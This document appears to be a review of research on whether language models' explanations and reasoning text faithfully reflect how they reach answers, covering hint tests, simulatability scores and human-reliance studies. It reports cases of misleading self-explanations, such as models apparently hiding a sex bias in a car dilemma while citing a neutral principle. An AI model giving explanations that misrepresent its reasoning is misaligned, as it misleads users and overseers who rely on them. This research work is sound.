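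In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning text that helped another AI predict its answers. On questions with planted hints, the training added 35 points to a score that penalises both missed and invented influences. On ordinary related questions without hints, predictions became only 2 points more accurate. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for it. Evidently, a model can get much better at hint tests without its explanations becoming much more informative in general.

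*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different problem. Better models fall for false hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. When Karvonen and colleagues used exam questions, Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer that they had to let some hints point to the right one. The problem is less serious for questions of opinion. In the study by Gema and colleagues, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's preference, even though the researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm side without the clue.

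### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, and testing it doesn't require a planted hint. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

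*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares predictions made with and without the explanation because, as in the tests by González and colleagues, accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. In one of its tasks, a language model reads a patient's record, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset whose record differs in one or two features, such as age. The question about this second patient is called a counterfactual. A predictor sees the first question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The model then answers the counterfactual itself, which shows whether the predictions were right.

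The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the predictor makes 30% fewer mistakes. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but it gives an NSG of 0.90 because only ten points were left to gain. A score of 1 means the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they lower accuracy. When accuracy is already high without explanations, the score becomes unstable because the denominator is small.

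The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas, and every question had two possible answers. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11% to 37% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

These figures are averages, and results varied widely by topic. NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't measurably help. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but size had no clear effect among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

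### Explanations from an outsider

A good explanation of heart disease might help a predictor no matter who wrote it. To test whether self-explanations contain information about the model that another model's explanations lack, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
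|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

*Averages for the top three models in each family, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.*

Self-explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outsiders' explanations gave predictors 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though the outsiders had only the question and the answer. Most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

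The small advantage that remains could arise without self-inspection. A model that has learned to treat chest pain as decisive will probably mention chest pain in its explanation and rely on it again for the next patient. Its explanation would then fit its later answers better than an outsider's would, even if the model never examined how it reached its first answer.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data about how changes to a prompt affected one of them. The model described by the data learned to predict these effects no better than the other model. They note that an earlier study with the same two models did find an advantage, in a narrower test with hints. It is therefore unsettled whether models have useful knowledge of themselves, and any such knowledge adds little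 to these explanations.

### Four men and four women

The paper also counts the cases in which an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened for 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model. Very small models had the highest rates, with 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight whoever was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men in both versions, although the explanation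 hadn't mentioned sex.

GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so the change could have been random. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes that less likely. A hint test would have missed the problem because the dilemma contained no planted hint.

This case, in which a model seems to hide a prejudice, isn't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the second person had a different education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think most failures occur because complicated judgements are hard to put into words, though these explanations still mislead users who rely on them.

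### Which objections reach this test

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the standard tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because the tests rest on three assumptions that fail for these models. Some of their objections also apply to NSG, although they set simulatability aside in a footnote and so don't make that application in detail.

Randomness is the clearest example. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and no explanation can predict a random choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this effect by having two models answer every second question many times, then calculating the NSG of a hypothetical predictor that always knew the more likely answer. This was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual score of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the first model's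 distance from a perfect score and a seventh of the second's, so the objection is right but leaves most of the shortfall unexplained.

Language models are also sensitive to trivial changes of wording, punctuation or spacing. This is a serious problem for tests that assume similar inputs produce similar reasoning, but NSG does not rely on that assumption. If a small change flips the answer and nothing in the explanation indicated that it would, the explanation deserves a low score. The sensitivity does limit how widely a score applies, because a differently worded prompt might produce other answers, though the researchers reached the same conclusions with several versions of their prompts. If asking for an explanation changes the answers, the score may also not hold for the same model when it is not asked to explain.

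Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still label a review's sentiment when every word that expresses it has been deleted, because the model uses background knowledge. Deleting words can also produce unnatural text, which can cause odd behaviour such as a refusal to answer. These objections hardly apply to NSG, which deletes nothing and, in the main tests, takes the second question from the same real dataset as the first.

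### When the predictor is an AI model

All five predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were AI models. They bring their own background knowledge to the test, and they may read an explanation differently from a person.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on texts chosen so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or any example of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes.

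Explanations of three kinds changed most predictions very little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mainly solve the task themselves and then assume the classifier did the same. Telling the predictors to simulate another model generally made their predictions worse.

NSG subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations, so background knowledge alone can't produce a positive score. But the overlap in mistakes is a reason to be cautious about using AI predictors in place of people. If AI systems tend to make mistakes in the same places, an AI predictor may need only a hint from the explanation where a person would need the full reasoning.

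Even AI predictors don't benefit from self-explanations on every kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of surprising model behaviour from realistic conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return, but it did so only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They had two Qwen models explain their own surprising behaviour, and asked five AI predictors whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. The predictors did no better with the self-explanations than with the conversation alone.

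Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, and the strong predictors had already done well without them.

Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. A patient's record lists a handful of features, so an explanation that names the important ones helps a lot in predicting the next answer. A conversation has no such list, and the cause of the model's behaviour may be something nobody would think to mention, such as the name of a variable. The team also chose surprising behaviour, which an ordinary-sounding explanation is least likely to help predict. But people often want an explanation because the behaviour surprised them.

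Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied other open-ended tasks in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They found that explanations helped observers predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

### When the predictor is a person

Before chatbots became common, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students to predict how classifiers would label film reviews and income records, first without explanations and then with them. Five algorithms generated the explanations, not the classifiers themselves. As in the study by Poché and colleagues, the classifiers were wrong on half of the basic test items, so students couldn't predict their answers reliably by giving the correct label.

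Only two results showed a clear benefit. The attribution method LIME raised students' accuracy by about 11 points on income records. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised it by about 10 points when students predicted the label of an altered input. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. One explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason for a film review's positive label, which didn't help students predict what would happen when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary".

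Chen and colleagues applied the test to models' explanations of their own answers. People read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and inferred how the model would answer related yes/no questions. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there. Reasoning written before the answer and reasons written after it worked about equally well, and more plausible explanations didn't lead to better predictions.

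The 80% is hard to compare with NSG, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predicted without explanations. They also left out questions that the explanation didn't settle. Still, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other, which seems to support the use of AI predictors. But these people had passed a qualification test and followed a rule to infer only what the explanation logically implied. The agreement shows that GPT-4 could apply the same rule, but not that it reads explanations as an ordinary user would.

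Hong and Roth (2026) ran the closest human counterpart to the NSG test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions on general knowledge, before and after reading its explanation of a first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

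AI judges in the same study gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because part of the weaker judge's gain may come from answering more often. Without an explanation, it was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than guessing, but it could probably decline to answer and have that counted as a mistake. The rate of agreement between the AI judge and the human participants is more informative. They made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match 50% of the time.

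On this evidence, the result of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't extend to people. The paper shows that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour and that other AI models can use some of it. People might do better with patient records than with general knowledge, because they could check which features the explanation names. The 2026 study also used GPT-4, which is much older than the models in the NSG test. A fair comparison would test people on the same 7,000 pairs, or a sample of them.

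Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. But some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and their comments suggest that a persuasive detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although predictions barely improved.

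## Whether readers can follow a model's reasoning text

Reasoning text comes before the answer and often reads like a record of how the model reached it. *ReTrace*, a tool for displaying such text by Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), includes a typical example that reads like a person thinking. DeepSeek-R1 has to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. It adds up what she has, gets an answer of $5, writes "Let me double-check", recalculates, rereads the question, sets up an equation and gets $5 again.

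### Notes on a whiteboard

A language model writes one token at a time. It processes everything written so far, calculates the next token, adds it to the end and starts again. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds and *M* is the model, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ followed by *M*(*S*ₖ)

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model writing reasoning text to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and has time to add only one word before each reset. The person would write down the results they needed later but leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, and they might use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

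The model benefits from writing for the same reason. It can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, and writing lets it build on earlier results. The words don't have to describe the calculation for this to work. Levy and colleagues describe a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the ones before it: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but a reader can't tell from the list how it calculated any of them. If it worked out two numbers per round and wrote down only the second, the list would be 1, 5, 42. If it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 whenever it read one, the list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

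These examples show what could happen but don't establish what language models usually do. Models learn their English from people, and in Betty's case the sums are correct and lead to the answer. But some training methods reward only the final answer, so they don't penalise a misleading account of how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still answered accurately. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that "hmm" and "aha!" may not serve the same function for a model as for a person.

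Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. This is more absolute than the view that one of them, Goldberg, had defended with Jacovi in 2020, that faithfulness is a matter of degree. In the hint tests, reasoning models sometimes mentioned the hint that had influenced their answer, which fits the 2020 view more easily. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science "far from settled", although by then a reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

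### Which sentence mattered?

Earlier in 2025, three of the same researchers, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. A reader who can't do this is unlikely to reconstruct the model's process from the text.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school maths problems and split the reasoning texts into sentences. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model generate the later one again. The model always chose its most probable next token and ran on the same hardware, so only the deletion could change the result. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new versions were in meaning, from 1 to 10. If the meaning changed substantially, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

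Eighty people each answered 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw the start of what the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

In one question, DeepSeek-R1 calculates the price of 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that. The model correctly arrives at $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Without a sentence like this, it would have continued with "Therefore, the total cost should be".

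| Option | Content of the earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see." |
| B | Every second glass is 60% of the price. |
| C | So every other glass is cheaper. |
| D | 60% of $5 is $3. |

At least half of the participants chose D, which seems sensible because a doubt about the total could well be a doubt about the discount. The correct answer was A. When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the beginning, the model no longer generated text questioning its result.

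On average, people answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did those who took longer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%.)

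People were right much more often about DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than about Qwen (20.9%), a difference that the average doesn't show. They evidently had some insight into DeepSeek-R1's text, whereas a score below 25% suggests that Qwen's text led them to the wrong sentences. But with only about 25 questions per model, the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

### What a deletion measures

Some of the answers marked wrong in this study are reasonable. In one question, Qwen wrote that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle and that Seattle has 20. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose the sentence about four times as many sheep, but the answer counted as correct was "Seattle has 20 sheep".

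The multiplication needs both facts, but each appears twice in the reasoning text, so neither deletion removed a fact completely. The test measured how one sentence affected what the model wrote next, not which facts the model used. Erasure tests have the same problem with the cold soup and the rude waiter, because either complaint can substitute for the other.

The test can also exaggerate small effects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that DeepSeek-R1 had a 51% chance of writing "Wait" with "Okay, let's see" in place and a 49% chance without it. Because the model always chose the most probable token, deleting "Okay, let's see" would change its next sentence completely, and the phrase would count as a crucial step. Having the model write the target many times with some randomness would show how large the influence was.

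In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose a tool that would let users strike out part of a model's reasoning and have the model continue without it. They warn that the same claim may remain elsewhere in the conversation. They also point out that a different continuation doesn't prove the edit caused the change, because models vary their output anyway.

Still, the participants knew what the test was measuring. They had instructions to find the sentence whose absence would significantly change the target, and a hint that showed how the target would change. They couldn't predict the effect of a deletion, which is a real gap in their understanding of the model, like the gap Don's manager would have if she didn't know about the full stop.

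The researchers acknowledge that they used only easy maths problems and two openly available models, asked about one direct influence at a time, and treated each sentence as a single unit. They expect similar results on other subjects but have not tested this.

### Following the process and checking the answer

A reader can check the price of the glasses without knowing why DeepSeek-R1 paused. Each pair of glasses costs $5 + $3 = $8, and 16 glasses make eight pairs, so the total is 8 × $8 = $64. These steps are valid no matter who wrote them or why. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people to follow the model's process rather than check its answer, so their result doesn't show that reasoning text is useless for finding mistakes.

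The rejected loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know how the lender's model reached its decision, and a valid argument for refusing the loan wouldn't show what the model had relied on. Reasoning text can therefore help someone check a sum but still be a poor basis for a notice of refusal.

People do fairly well at checking easy, short solutions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, students looked for planted mistakes in maths solutions of four to seven steps. They identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with an interactive graph. They correctly judged whether a whole solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time with text and 85.6% with the graph. Both rates are below the 90% a student would have scored by calling every solution wrong, since nine of every ten contained a mistake.

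In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose participants who, unlike those students, mostly couldn't have solved the problems themselves. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were divided into groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

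| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

*From Palod and colleagues; differences calculated from their figures.*

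In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two about as well as people who saw the arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of a few points means little. More worryingly, people who saw the reasoning text still accepted over half of the wrong answers.

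Participants also rated whether the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 56.5% of the reasoning texts and 83% of the arguments written afterwards, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments and had played no part in producing the answers. People evidently felt they understood the process better after reading a clear case for the answer than after reading the model's own reasoning text.

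Readers judged the answers more accurately when they found the reasoning text unhelpful. In those cases they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Perhaps DeepSeek-R1 writes more confusingly about problems it gets wrong. If so, its reasoning text looks less plausible when the answer is wrong, as the theorem about convincing explanations requires, and tidying the text could make wrong answers harder to spot.

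### Tidier versions

Many users see only a tidied version of a model's reasoning text. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead of the original. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI's developer interface also hides the reasoning text, while those for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return it. A summary may misrepresent the reasoning text, which may itself misrepresent the model's process.

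Felder and colleagues cite a small DeepSeek model whose reasoning text averages more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions, far more than most people will read to check one answer. To shorten the text, their tool uses another AI model to divide it into phases and summarise each one. Users can click through to the original words. In a test with 18 people and three problems, participants described the model's strategy more accurately with this display than with the raw text, and found the task less tiring. However, the test covered only the strategy described in the text, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text matches what happened inside the model.

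Some edited versions of reasoning text sound more like live thought than the original warrants. For the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers considered the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro too long to show people, so they had an AI model replace it with three reasons for the decision. These were written in the first person, as if the writer were still figuring things out. Any trust this text produced was therefore trust in an imitation of thinking written after the decision.

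### Six ways to set out a solution

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning in a study with 50 students. GPT-5 worked through arithmetic, factual and logic problems, once in each format. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted mistakes in some of the solutions. Each student checked one problem in all six formats.

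| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| A series of smaller problems | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
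| A general template, then the solution | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

*From Lim and colleagues. Five students saw no difference in helpfulness. The last column covers only faulty solutions in which the student named a particular step.*

Lim and colleagues emphasise that students preferred the more structured formats but raised more false alarms with them. The evidence for both claims is thin. The format with a plan beat plain step-by-step text by only 13 votes to 11, and students rated the plain text easier to understand, at 4.12 out of 5 against 3.62. The false alarm rates of 19.2% and 7.7% come from five and two responses, respectively. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.42, so chance could easily explain the difference. The false alarms also include responses from students who said they couldn't tell whether there was a mistake.

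The difference in finding the faulty step is much larger. With plain text, 21 of 22 students found it, compared with 12 of 21 for the format with a plan. Chance in the students' answers is unlikely to explain this difference, but the planted mistakes may explain more of it than the format does. Each of these two formats had only six faulty solutions. None of the 12 students who found the mistake in a planned solution classified it as the researchers had, so those mistakes may have been ambiguous.

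The test was also easier than checking a real answer. Students saw the same problem six times and could compare the versions, which may be why they noticed that something was wrong in over 90% of faulty solutions in every format. GPT-5 had written the solutions on request, and they averaged fewer than four steps, unlike the long reasoning texts that models produce before answering.

Even with these short solutions, students disagreed about which step mattered most for the final answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored from 0.11 for the template format to 0.37 for the majority vote. They scored 0.30 for plain step-by-step text, although almost everyone who named a faulty step in that format picked the right one.

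## Checking contracts with highlighted evidence

In most of the experiments so far, people rated, predicted or checked a model's output. At work, they more often make a decision themselves and consider the model's output along with other information. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation. Each participant read non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which a company promises to keep another's information secret, and judged a claim about each one, such as that the company receiving the information may sometimes copy it. A model had already judged the same claim, and some participants also saw which words of the contract had mattered most to the model.

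To find out whether those words helped, the researchers needed a way to measure people's reliance on the model.

### Following the model or making the same mistake

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often people's final answers match the model's when the model is wrong. Suppose Ruth and Omar each check ten contracts that the model has misjudged. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ruth | Omar |
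|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the prediction | 8 | 2 |
| Gave the model's wrong answer before seeing it | 2 | 8 |
| Gave the model's wrong answer in the end | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 0 |

Ruth and Omar both ended up with the model's wrong answer on eight contracts, so both have an overreliance of 80%. But Ruth changed six right answers to match the model's prediction, while Omar had misread all eight contracts before he saw it. Hiding the prediction would help Ruth a great deal but make no difference to Omar.

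To tell them apart, researchers have to ask for an answer before they show the prediction. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a two-step design of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It gives two figures:

share corrected = wrong first answers that people correct / all wrong first answers where the model is right

share kept = right first answers that people keep / all right first answers where the model is wrong

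Ruth kept two of her eight right answers (25%), and Omar kept both of his. A useful explanation should raise either the share of right answers kept or the share of wrong answers corrected, without lowering the other.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a clinical study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, used the two-step design. Correct predictions made participants more likely to correct a wrong answer, while incorrect predictions either made no significant difference or misled them. After an incorrect prediction, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 points with an explanation and 0.056 without one. An explanation should lower confidence in such cases, but these estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

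The design is hard to use with experts because a lawyer with plenty of time will usually read a contract correctly, which leaves the model nothing to add. When Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave five people with legal training a short agreement and a longer one, all five judged the short one correctly and four judged the longer one correctly. The researchers therefore set a time limit in the main experiment. Separating the effects of the prediction and the explanation would have taken three answers per contract, as in the multi-stage design of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which they thought too tiring. Instead, they let people look at the prediction before their first answer and asked again after the explanation. This isolates what the explanation adds, but people may already have adopted the model's prediction as their first answer.

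### Better than either alone

Good reliance should make the person and the model more accurate together than either is alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call this complementary performance. They reviewed studies that had reported benefits from explanations and found that none of the human-AI teams had clearly achieved it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an AI system that provided explanations. The system alone scored 87.0%, so using it without the people would have been more accurate.

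Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers on which the person also ends up right, and *s* the share of its wrong answers on which the person ends up right. Then

team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

and the team beats the model only if

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

In other words, people have to correct the model's mistakes more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that people could wrongly change.

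### Which tasks are worth testing

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose contracts after auditing 53 English datasets used to develop and test explanations of language models. They asked whether anyone would seek and act on the model's output, whether the inputs were realistic, and whether the task took people a lot of effort or they did it badly.

Many popular datasets fail. One asks what a waiter will do at the end of your meal, and nobody needs an AI system for that. Another asks whether a health claim is true but supplies a professional fact-checker's report on the same claim, which wouldn't exist yet for a new claim. A collection of laptop reviews has an average length of 15 words, so people can read the review and ignore the model. (Don's review would fail for the same reason.)

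Only 17 of the 53 datasets were suitable for studying reliance. The researchers also wanted mistakes to have consequences, because trust involves accepting a risk. Six of the 17 met this condition, but two of those had badly garbled text. The researchers recommend the remaining four, which cover medical treatments, scientific claims, Indian court cases and non-disclosure agreements.

The researchers admit that their risk ratings are subjective. They estimated effort mostly from length, with a cutoff of 272 words, but a short logic puzzle can take longer to work through than a text of that length. Still, even a generous reading of the criteria would exclude much of the material the field uses to test explanations.

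Another condition was that the model be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it could work alone. On the medical dataset, the researchers' model had to find the relevant article itself, and its search succeeded for only 3% of questions. They concluded that it did not yet make sense to pair people with that model.

### Seven minutes per contract

For the contracts, they trained Flan-T5-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to label each claim as agreeing with the contract, contradicting it, or not covered by it. It labeled 88.7% of the test cases correctly.

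The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and required a degree in administration and law, a job in a legal function and fluent English. Some recruits in early trials still behaved suspiciously, so the researchers added an entrance exam, which about 74% passed. Each of the five versions of the experiment had 35 to 40 participants, who each judged up to six contracts and were paid $12.45 an hour.

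Participants had seven minutes per claim and couldn't move on for the first 90 seconds. The button that revealed the model's prediction appeared after 30–45 or 50–70 seconds, with the exact delay randomized so that people wouldn't simply wait it out. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. In the versions without explanations, people revealed the prediction for 3.3 to 3.8 of their six contracts on average.

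The first version showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. The second added an "I don't know" option and asked participants to imagine they were paralegals whose past mistakes had harmed clients. The third added feedback after each decision. The last two kept all of this and added an explanation. One highlighted the 5%, 10% or 20% of the contract's words that a gradient method ranked as most important. The other showed the three training examples that had most influenced the prediction, with their important words highlighted.

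| Version | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Points behind the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| With role and "I don't know" | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| With feedback as well | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| With feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| With feedback and training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

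*From Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues. The last column compares F1 scores.*

Every team did worse than the model alone. People in the feedback version corrected 26.9% of the model's mistakes. Using the model's test accuracy as *a*, they would have matched the model if they had changed about 3.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but they changed 15.8%. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the participants would have done even worse alone.

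The fair comparison for the explanations is the version with feedback, which was otherwise the same. People with highlights were right slightly more often when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were right less often, 14.8% of the time compared with 26.9%. These percentages fit 4 of 27 answers and 7 of 26, so the difference may be only three answers. The experiment is too small to show that highlights cause overreliance, but it gives no sign that they help people catch the model's errors, which was their purpose.

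The second answers support the same conclusion. The researchers' breakdown evidently covers both kinds of explanation, since it has too many cases for one version. When the model was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people corrected 11 answers and left 36 wrong. When both were right, people switched to a wrong answer 15 times. When only the person was right, people abandoned 3 of 8 right answers. Across these cases, people corrected 11 wrong answers and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the 11 corrections may not be due to the explanation, because the second page also showed the prediction, which some people may not have revealed earlier.

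The explanations were also compared with a weak baseline, a prediction shown with a confidence score. The instructions described the score as the probability that the model was right, but the researchers later found no clear relation between the score and the model's accuracy. Explanations are of little use if they don't help people more than a prediction with a nearly meaningless number beside it. But nobody tested whether the gradient highlights were faithful to this model, and better highlights might have helped more. We can't tell from the study whether the explanations were bad or people failed to use good ones.

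### Sending only some contracts to people

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the setup, since someone who reads a contract carefully enough to judge the model's answer hardly needs that answer. They therefore tried using a separate "deferral" model to pick out the contracts that the first model had probably misjudged, so that people would read only those.

None of the deferral models worked. The researchers rank a trained version of GPT-3.5 as the best because it caught 30% of the wrong predictions, but it also flagged 30% of the right ones, so it did no better than picking contracts at random. GPT-4o, after seeing 30 examples, flagged a larger share of the wrong predictions (17.5%) than of the right ones (10.7%). Adding the highlights to its input lowered the share of wrong predictions it flagged to 15%.

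In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 participants only contracts that the model had misjudged, warned them that the model was most likely wrong, and showed them highlights or training examples. Participants chose the correct label in 34.2% of 73 cases. There were three labels, so anyone who ruled out the model's answer and guessed between the other two would have scored about 50%.

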